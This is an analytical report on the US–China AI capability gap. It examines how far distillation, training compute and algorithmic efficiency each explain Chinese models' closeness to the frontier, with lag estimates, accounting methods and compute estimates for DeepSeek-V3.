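# How Much of a Chinese AI Model's Capability Comes from Distillation, Compute and Algorithmic Innovation

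## The question and the gap it tries to explain

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. Nearly all of the strongest ones come from the United States and China. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models). They all train their models on specialized chips. According to Hindustan Times, each of the American tech giants has more advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors together. A leading Chinese developer has perhaps a tenth of the computing power of a leading American one, yet its best models are only months behind.

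Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is nearly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 by one measure, but it appears to have needed far less computation to train. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, a sixteenth as many, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. On Epoch's scale of general capability, GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145. The best American models have gained about 14 points a year on that scale since September 2024, and at that rate a five-point gap is about four months of progress.

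Analysts attribute the capability of Chinese AI models to three causes. Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation. They also have substantial computing power of their own, and they have developed or adopted methods that get more capability from the same amount of computation. Hardly anyone denies that all three contribute, but people disagree, sometimes wildly, about how much each contributes.

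### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights in stages.

In pre-training, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the internet. At each position, the developer adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of general skill this way. It can then continue text fluently, but it is an unreliable assistant because a question on the internet may well be followed by another question instead of an answer.

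Supervised fine-tuning makes the same kind of adjustment using far fewer and far better examples. Each example pairs a request with a good response, sometimes with the working written out. People or another model can write these examples.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) doesn't need example responses. The developer sets problems whose solutions a program can check, such as equations with known answers or code that must pass tests, and the model makes many attempts at each. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Improving a model this way takes a lot of compute, because each attempt can run to thousands of tokens and the model learns little from the failed ones.

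Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training", and they have quickly shifted compute to it. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, cites an estimate by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and should take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. Qian also points out that American and Chinese developers pre-train largely on the same text. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and the big Chinese platforms block outside crawlers from what their users write.

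If Qian is right, raw text explains little of the difference between the two countries' models, and the explanation more likely lies in post-training. Post-training is also where a competitor gains most from an American model's outputs. A frontier developer, meaning one with the best available models, has no stronger model to imitate and must pay for all of RL's failed attempts, while a developer a few months behind can collect the finished solutions and fine-tune on them.

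### The three causes defined

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the strict sense of the word, the student's training uses the teacher's full probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 95%, Sydney 3%, and spread the remaining 2% over tens of thousands of other tokens. Strict distillation adjusts the student's weights until its own probabilities match that whole list, usually by making the following sum as small as possible:

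Σ p_T(v) · log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

Here v runs over all possible next tokens, p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, and p_S(v) is the student's. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Every position in a text then provides information about the entire vocabulary, including the teacher's probability for each incorrect token.

In the loose sense, the student's developer has only the text that the teacher produced (in the example, the one word "Canberra") and fine-tunes on it as on any other text. Many people also call it distillation when a developer uses a teacher to clean training data or grade the student's answers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that real distillation technically requires access to the teacher model itself, but accepts that using a stronger model to judge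 a weaker one's output can count. American companies sell the text of their closed models' answers but don't release the full probabilities, so a Chinese developer can distill those models only in the loose sense. When people argue publicly about distillation in Chinese AI, they almost always mean the loose sense.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). It differs from the computing power a company owns or rents, because the same chips also run experiments and answer customers' requests. A shortage of chips therefore limits the size of the final training run and, as Qian notes of Chinese labs, leaves researchers less free to try new ideas.

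Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute. If developer A needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a given score and developer B needs a quarter of that, B is four times as efficient. The advantage may come from a better network design, a better training procedure or cleaner data. Some of these improvements are independent innovation, meaning the developer found them itself, while others are methods it rebuilt from someone else's paper.

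The definitions of distillation and efficiency overlap, because a student model trained on a good teacher's solutions reaches a given score with less compute. An analyst who measures efficiency as capability per operation therefore includes the gains from distillation, and has to subtract them before crediting the developer with the rest.

### From test scores to a lag in months

Analysts compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. No single benchmark works for long, because a test that was too hard for every model in 2023 is too easy for most models in 2026. Many estimates of the gap therefore rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes as combining many benchmarks into a single capability scale. The index included more than 45 benchmarks at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi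 K2* page.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem with pupils who sat different exams. Each model has one unknown capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. scaling01 gives an example from Anthropic's own version of the index. On that version, a capability of slightly under 130 corresponds to a score of 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The older model Claude 3 Opus sits a little below that point, and its actual score was 50.4%.

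The approach works even when models have not all taken the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count. But a single number hides differences between fields, such as when a model matches the frontier in coding but is far behind in mathematics. The number is also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, a width equal to more than three months of American progress at 14 points a year.

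To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. In late July 2025, for instance, Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out about four months earlier and scored 144.0, but fell short of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April and scored 146.8. No Chinese model had passed o3 by the time Epoch's data ended in December, so the lag grew by a day each day and had more than doubled by then. Lags generally grow between Chinese releases and drop on release day, which is a good reason to distrust any figure computed in the week of a launch.

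Epoch's lag is backward-looking, meaning that it measures how long ago the leaders had the capability that the trailing model has now. A forward-looking lag measures how long the trailing developers will need to reach the leaders' present level, so it requires a forecast. If the trailing developers are Δ points behind and gain s_F points a year while the leaders gain s_L, the backward-looking lag is Δ/s_L years and the forward-looking lag is Δ/s_F years. The two are equal only if both groups improve at the same rate. For example, if the gap is 8 points, the leaders gain 14 points a year and the trailing developers gain 10, the backward-looking lag is about seven months and the forward-looking lag is nearly ten.

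scaling01's estimates for Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, show how far apart they can be in practice. On a preliminary ECI score, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models from earlier in the year, which gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April. The trend for Chinese models as a group implied 11 months from Mythos Preview's release, and Moonshot's own steeper trend about eight and a half. Mythos Preview had no effect at all on the backward-looking figure, because Kimi K3 was nowhere near it. A jump at the frontier shows up at once in a forward-looking lag, whereas a backward-looking one can miss it for months.

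### The estimates so far

Epoch finds that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The largest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download and run them, lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This lag is not the same as the lag for Chinese models, because Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller ones. Journalists often use the two interchangeably because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

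The seven-month and four-month figures don't show that the gap has nearly halved, because they cover different periods and groups of models and use different rules for deciding that one model has caught up with another. The open-weight study used a lenient rule. Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted a model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the gap rose from four months to six. The average gap in points was 8, which at 14 points a year is almost seven months. Epoch itself compares the four months with its earlier open-weight study, which found an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so by that measure the gap grew slightly. Epoch also gives two reasons to think the true gap is larger. Open-weight models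 tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune harder for the public ones, and the closed labs do not always release their best models.

Government testers have reached broadly similar estimates. According to Inc. Russia, the US standards institute NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on cyberattack tasks and reported in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, while earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten.

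Estimates from the last quarter of 2026 differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Early in October, Hindustan Times reported that researchers usually put the lag at three to six months. The same week, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cited a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. This is the most favorable recent estimate for China and probably the least informative. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but converting that difference into a time lag requires knowing how long ago an American model scored 81.1. Also, only three of the top 15 models on the list were Chinese.

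By November, reports described a widening gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis by Alexander Barry, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. His figure covers only open-weight models and cyber skills, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* appears to have repeated it as a gap in general intelligence. Tom's Hardware also warned that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, a projection that depends on how much effect new restrictions have. Its strongest evidence is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. However, Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which somewhat lowered the Chinese models' relative standing. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot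 AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a gap of 11 to 12 points on the same index. It also reported that, on a different index, the model had taken 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American one. EconoTimes gives little detail, so its figure deserves little weight.

This evidence makes it plausible that the gap has widened since the summer, but nobody has yet shown this on a broad measure of capability using the same method throughout.

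| Source | Models that trail | Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 under a strict rule) |
| NIST, in Inc. Russia | Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | NIST's tests | April 2026 | about 8 months |
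| AISI | Open-weight (GLM-5.2) | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Chinese (Kimi K3) | Preliminary ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months backward, about 8.6 to 11 forward |
| Hindustan Times | Chinese | Researchers' usual figure | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Barry | Open-weight (GLM-5.3) | Cyber version of the ECI | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese | Projection | November 2026 | up to 9 months |

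### The dispute and why the split matters

The argument began in earnest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and came close to the best American models of the day. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) play down R1 because, in their view, nobody used it for economically valuable work, but they think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Kimi K3 was the second shock. Until July 2026, American executives and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*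 put the gap at a couple of weeks. scaling01 replied that the size of the gap depended mostly on the choice of benchmark, since Kimi K3 trailed by about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and by about five months on the ECI. The causes of China's progress are also disputed. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of harvesting its models' answers on a large scale. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress rests on distillation, and Bloomberg Intelligence credits growing expertise and skill at getting the most out of Chinese chips.

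American policy targets two of the three causes separately. Export controls on chips, and rules against renting them out to Chinese firms through data centers elsewhere in Asia, reduce training compute. Account bans, detection systems and hidden reasoning reduce distillation. If Chinese models keep up mostly through distillation, tighter chip controls will achieve less than hoped as long as anyone with an account can query American models. If compute matters most, policing customers has only a modest effect, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may give up 5 to 7% of its revenue to do it. Neither set of measures does much about methods that Chinese researchers invent themselves, except that fewer chips mean fewer experiments. By the autumn of 2026 the United States was using both at once, which makes their separate effects harder to distinguish.

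Forecasts of the American lead also depend on how much of Chinese models' capability comes from distillation. Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. If the comparison holds, Chinese progress slows whenever American progress does, so the United States would keep most of its lead if it slowed down. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, seems to share the premise. In July he told his staff that the firm would do without distillation, because distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let anyone get ahead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. But if Chinese models' capability comes mainly from their makers' own compute and ideas, they will keep improving even when American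 progress slows.

That possibility worries people who want AI development to slow down for safety's sake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and Qian reports hearing in Washington that stricter controls on chips and distillation would make such a pause easier to accept. She doubts that the size of the lead really drives the policy, and says nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough.

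## What it means to give each cause a share

Saying that half of a model's capability comes from distillation has no definite meaning unless the model is compared with a specific other model. If that is a much older model, the shares explain all the capability that developers have built up since. Comparing the model with the same developer's previous one explains only the latest improvement. For Chinese models, the most important comparison is with the best American model of the day, because the puzzle is how they came so close to it with so much less compute. The shares can be very different under each comparison, so a figure calculated for one can't be used for another.

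### Effective compute

Analysts put the causes on a common scale by converting each into compute. A method that cuts the operations needed for a given score to a quarter has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because compute would otherwise have to rise fourfold to match it. Distillation can have a gain of the same kind. Multiplying both gains by the actual training compute gives the effective compute:

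effective compute = training compute × algorithmic factor × distillation factor

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, using methods four times as efficient as some reference and a teacher model that has the same effect as doubling the compute. The model should be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations using the reference methods and no teacher.

The factors multiply, whereas shares have to add up to 100%. Logarithms get around this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Write c, a and d for the ratios between two models' training compute, algorithmic factors and distillation factors. Distillation's share of the difference between the models is

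log d / (log c + log a + log d)

and the other two shares have log c or log a on top. Only ratios will do here. The base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute might be 24 if one counts single operations and 12 if one counts trillions of them, so a model on its own has no shares.

A hypothetical Chinese model took 10²⁵ operations to train and has a distillation factor of 3. The table compares it with an early model, the Chinese model's predecessor and an equally capable leading American model, all trained without a teacher model.

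| Compared with | Training compute | Methods | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 10,000× (62%) | 100× (31%) | 3× (7%) |
| Predecessor | 2× (28%) | 2× (28%) | 3× (44%) |
| American leader | 0.1× (no share) | 3.3× (52%) | 3× (48%) |

The distillation factor is 3 in every row, but its share is 7%, 44% or 48%, depending on the row. In the last row, the two models have the same effective compute, so there is no difference to divide, and the percentages are shares of the tenfold efficiency that made up for the missing compute. Compute explains most of the model's total capability but none of its closeness to the frontier. The share in the middle row also depends on how much the predecessor relied on a teacher. If it had relied on one as much as the new model did, d would be 1 and distillation would explain none of the improvement, although both models needed it.

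### Closing a tenfold gap

When a model matches another with a tenth of the compute, its developer's methods and distillation must together have made training 10 times as efficient. If distillation provided a 2× gain, it accounts for log 2 / log 10, or 30%, of the total on a log scale, and the developer's methods must supply the remaining 5×. If distillation provided 3×, its share is 48%, and at 6× it is 78%. An analyst therefore has to distinguish a twofold gain from a sixfold one to know whether distillation was the minor or the dominant cause.

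Most Chinese models haven't quite caught up, so distillation's share depends on whether it is measured against the efficiency the developer achieved or the efficiency it would have needed to match the leader. Suppose the trailing model has half the leader's effective compute. Methods and distillation have then made up a factor of 5 out of the 10 needed. A distillation factor of 3 is 68% of the efficiency achieved but 48% of the efficiency needed. Both figures are correct, so anyone who publishes one should say which it is.

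Because a and d compare two developers, an improvement that both of them use cancels out. A new method from DeepSeek can therefore make its models much more capable without bringing them any closer to the frontier, once American labs have adopted it too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this comparison for developers that are short of compute, such as Zhipu and its Chinese rival MiniMax, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. Better methods of their own might not help them catch up, since testing ideas takes compute and Anthropic can read their papers too. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps the follower, though Epoch AI weakly guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

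### When the causes interact

The multiplicative model assumes that distillation is worth the same factor whatever methods the developer uses. That need not be true. Imagine four versions of a model with these scores on a 100-point test:

| | Old algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 40 | 45 |
| Distillation | 50 | 70 |

If each cause added the same number of points with or without the other, the version with both would score 55. It scores 70, so 15 points of the 30-point gain come from combining the two. Counting distillation first credits it with 10 points, the increase from 40 to 50, while counting it last credits it with 25, the increase from 45 to 70. Distillation's share of the gain is therefore one-third or five-sixths depending on the order, and the scores give no basis for choosing one order over the other.

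The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a group, is the average over all possible orders. With two causes there are two orders:

distillation: (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5

better algorithm: (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5

The values add up to the 30 points gained, so the shares are 58% and 42%. Three causes can be added in six orders, and there are eight possible versions of the model. The developer usually trains only the version with all three, so the analyst has to estimate most of the other scores.

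Shapley values settle the ambiguity by convention, splitting the 15 joint points equally even though nobody can say which cause produced them. They can also differ between methods that perform equally well. *Who's responsible?* (2019), which divides credit between learning algorithms and their training data, gives an example where several algorithms do equally well with 300 training examples but one gets the highest value. Shapley values also average over results from smaller sets of examples, so an algorithm can get credit for results that play no part in the final model.

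Real causes interact in both directions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how they can reinforce each other. Fine-tuning a model on good solutions lets it solve more problems during RL, which gives it more successes to learn from. A developer with a good RL method therefore gets more out of a teacher model's solutions.

Causes can also overlap, so that together they yield less than their separate effects would suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gains from several well-known improvements in small language models, first one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured combined gain was 7.9×.

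The algorithmic factor also depends on how much compute the developer has. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found it about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The increase from 8 to 29 is a joint effect of the transformer and compute, since a developer needs both to get it. How compute and algorithms interact in general is still an open question, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The answer matters for export controls because, if new methods bring gains only at scale, a developer without enough chips loses part of the benefit of its own ideas.

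### Growth accounting and the residual

Economists met the same problem decades earlier. An economy's output grows with more capital, more workers and better ways of using both, but statisticians can count only the capital and the workers. In the 1950s Robert Solow proposed subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from output growth, a procedure known as growth accounting. If output grows by 3% a year and the growth of capital and labor accounts for 1.7 points, the remaining 1.3 points are the residual. Economists read the residual as technological progress, although it also contains everything they failed to measure.

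An analyst of Chinese AI can do the same with logarithms:

log (algorithmic factor) = log (effective compute) − log (training compute) − log (distillation factor)

The analyst infers effective compute from benchmark scores, estimates training compute and the distillation factor separately, and treats what is left as the developer's own efficiency. Any error in the other three terms therefore ends up in the residual. In the tenfold example, a distillation factor of 3 leaves a residual of 3.3×, or about half of the gap on a log scale. Suppose the developer used three times as much compute as the analyst believed. The true gap would then be only 3.3×, distillation would explain nearly all of it, and the residual would fall to 1.1×, because most of the original residual was compute the analyst had not counted.

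The residual includes methods that the developer copied from others, cleaner data, and any benchmark tuning that raised scores without raising general capability, so even perfect measurements would not isolate independent innovation.

### The precedent: compute and algorithms since 2012

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried out this kind of accounting for language models in general. They gathered test results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia and newspaper text, and about 230 models had enough information to use. They then fitted an equation for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

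loss = L₀ + a / (N · e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^α + b / (T · e^(h(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here N is the number of weights, T the number of training tokens, Y the year the model came out and Y₀ a reference year. L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid, and the main version of the fit leaves it out because the data constrain it only weakly. The letters a, b, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6NT. The important terms are g and h, the yearly rates at which each weight and each token become more useful. If h were 0.5, a token would be as useful as about 1.65 tokens from the year before.

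The equation has no term for any particular algorithm. The fit treats any improvement over time that model size and the amount of data don't explain as algorithmic progress, so the algorithmic term is a residual, much like the Solow residual.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Using logarithms, compute's share is then 58%. They describe it as "slightly under two-thirds", and their chart shows compute growing 17 million-fold, which would make its share 62%. Such discrepancies have little effect on shares calculated from logarithms, since a factor of 17 in one input moves the result by only four points.

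The uncertainty about the halving time matters much more, because the 90% interval runs from two to 22 months. Over nine years, a 22-month halving time implies that algorithms contributed about a 30-fold gain, and a two-month halving time implies more than 10¹⁶-fold, which Ho and colleagues themselves find hard to believe. With a million-fold growth in compute, the algorithmic share could be anywhere from 20% to 73%.

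The equation is nonlinear, so the ratio of its coefficients doesn't give shares. They therefore also calculated Shapley values, which divide the improvement in predictions from one model to another between compute and algorithms. Compute got 60 to 95% of the credit and algorithms 5 to 40%. They call these values illustrative, and the ranges seem mostly to reflect which two models they compared. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the algorithmic share is 24% if the comparison starts from a 2012 network, 10% if it starts from a 2016 LSTM, and 7% if it starts from a 2018 transformer.

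Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of starting point can change the algorithmic factor. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The factor grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at 2× when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The method came from work on image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found algorithms about as important as compute, with ranges of 25 to 70% for algorithms, 30 to 55% for compute and 10 to 30% for data. So even the broad conclusion that compute matters more doesn't hold in every field.

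Another weakness is that developers don't choose their compute at random. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that they first test their algorithms in small experiments, then use the results to decide how much compute to use. If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, the fit attributes to data some of the gains that came from algorithms, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If they train on less data because their algorithms need less, the fit overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. Chinese developers may fit the second case, since a shortage of chips pushes them toward efficient methods.

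Whitfill also compares the fit with controlled experiments, in which loss falls much more steeply as data increases (an exponent of 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the fit). A first-pass correction for this difference would divide the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by nine, although the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. The full correction is probably too large, because it would shrink a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in very small models.

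A more basic problem with using the study by Ho and colleagues as a precedent for Chinese models is that it covers only pre-training and has no separate term for distillation. If a developer pre-trained a model on a teacher's outputs, the model would need fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and that reduction would count as better algorithms in the equation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish better data from better use of data.

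### Why the categories overlap

A teacher's solution to a hard mathematics problem is the product of the compute and methods that went into the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, count that compute explicitly. For strict distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, they write the total cost as

student's training + x × running the teacher + y × training the teacher

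where x and y are 1 if one charges the student for that item and 0 if not. They trained students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula to the results. With both x and y at 0, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute. With y at 1, the student always comes out worse than an ordinary model of the same size and the same total compute. Distillation therefore saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

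A Chinese developer that learns from Claude uses almost none of its own compute to train or run the teacher, because Anthropic does both. The developer pays at most for access. A distillation factor of 3 is therefore a saving in the developer's own compute. When both companies' compute is counted, much of that saving is American compute that Anthropic used.

Running the teacher takes a lot of compute. According to Busbridge and colleagues' formula, computing a teacher's probabilities for a text takes about a third as much compute as training the student on it if the two models are equally large, and more than three times as much if the teacher is ten times as large. CNAS notes that when this work happens on American servers, Chinese developers can use their own scarce chips for something else. If they use them for a longer training run, the extra capability is counted as a gain from training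 compute, even though access to the teacher made it possible.

Distillation also overlaps with methods. A developer that chooses good prompts, discards bad answers and mixes the rest well with other data gets more from the same teacher. Whether that extra gain counts as distillation or innovation is a matter of definition. The American contribution can also be missed entirely. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model and published the result, others can distill from that. A company that never prompted Claude may then appear not to have benefited from it, and the benefit is counted in the company's residual.

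### Accounting shares and counterfactuals

An accounting share is the part of the actual result credited to one cause. A counterfactual contribution is how much worse the model would have been without that cause, after the developer had adapted to its absence. In the four-version example, removing distillation lowers the score from 70 to 45, but a developer that lost access to American models would be unlikely to keep the same plan. It could learn from open-weight models, pay experts to write solutions, or put more compute into RL. If these substitutes brought the score back to 60, the counterfactual contribution of distillation would be 10 points, below its Shapley value of 17.5.

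The contribution could also be larger than 25 points. If a developer's earlier models also had a teacher, they would have been weaker without one, and each would have been a worse starting point for the next. CNAS describes such a cycle, in which better post-training produces better data for later pre-training. The length of time a developer has gone without the teacher therefore matters as much as the quality of its substitutes.

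Counterfactual contributions don't have to add up to 100%. Even without any adaptation, removing distillation eliminates 25 of the 30 points gained, and removing the better algorithm eliminates 20. So most of the gain would not have happened without distillation, and the same is true of the algorithm.

Officials deciding whether to restrict access to American models need the counterfactual, because they want to know what the restriction would change. Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation is a counterfactual claim. It doesn't mean that distillation accounts for half of what Chinese models can do, or even for half of the efficiency that keeps them close.

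CNAS explains that measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, identical conditions would prevent the lab from replacing the distilled data with something else, so the experiment would give the equivalent of the 25 points but not show the effect of adaptation.

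The pattern of benchmark results can't replace the experiment. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. That could be because coding skills are easy to distill, or because developers with few chips concentrate on the skills customers pay for.

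## Estimating the compute

To divide a model's capability among its sources, an analyst first needs to know how many operations its training took, which developers rarely publish. Analysts estimate the number either from the size of the model and the amount of training text, or from the number of hours the chips ran. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1, for analysts to try both methods.

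### Counting parameters and tokens

The first method multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Predicting the next token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the network to find out how each weight should change takes about four more.

The parameters are "active" if they take part in processing a given token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

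6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 671 billion parameters would have made the compute estimate 18 times too high. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, including attention, which relates each token to the ones before it.

### Counting chip-hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

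A chip's peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second it can theoretically perform. Utilization is the fraction of that speed used for the model's calculations. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put the H800's peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek used for much of the work. At full speed, pre-training would have come to

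(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (1.513 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.45 × 10²⁵ operations

Denain and Wu assume that H800s achieve 15 to 35% of their peak performance in pre-training, which gives a compute estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first method's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is near the middle of that range, within a factor of 1.6 of either end. The two methods agree exactly if utilization was 23%.

The agreement is limited evidence because it depends on an assumed utilization, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows the real figure. Epoch AI's general guide gives 30 to 50% for large training runs, which would put DeepSeek-V3 at 4.4 × 10²⁴ to 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu chose a lower range because the H800 has slower memory and slower connections than the H100, the chip it is based on. The agreement also depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, the H800's peak is only 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations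 per second, and utilization would have to be 35% for the methods to agree.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a partly independent check. It uses a rule of thumb that a developer should train on 20 tokens per parameter, instead of DeepSeek's own token count. For 671 billion parameters, that gives 13.4 trillion tokens. Its formulas then predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported.

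Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the weights, but the numbers of training tokens and GPU-hours are self-reported. To hide a much larger run, DeepSeek would have had to understate both by about the same factor.

### The 2026 models

DeepSeek also gave the necessary numbers for its next generation in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The estimate for LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, comes from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026).

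| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
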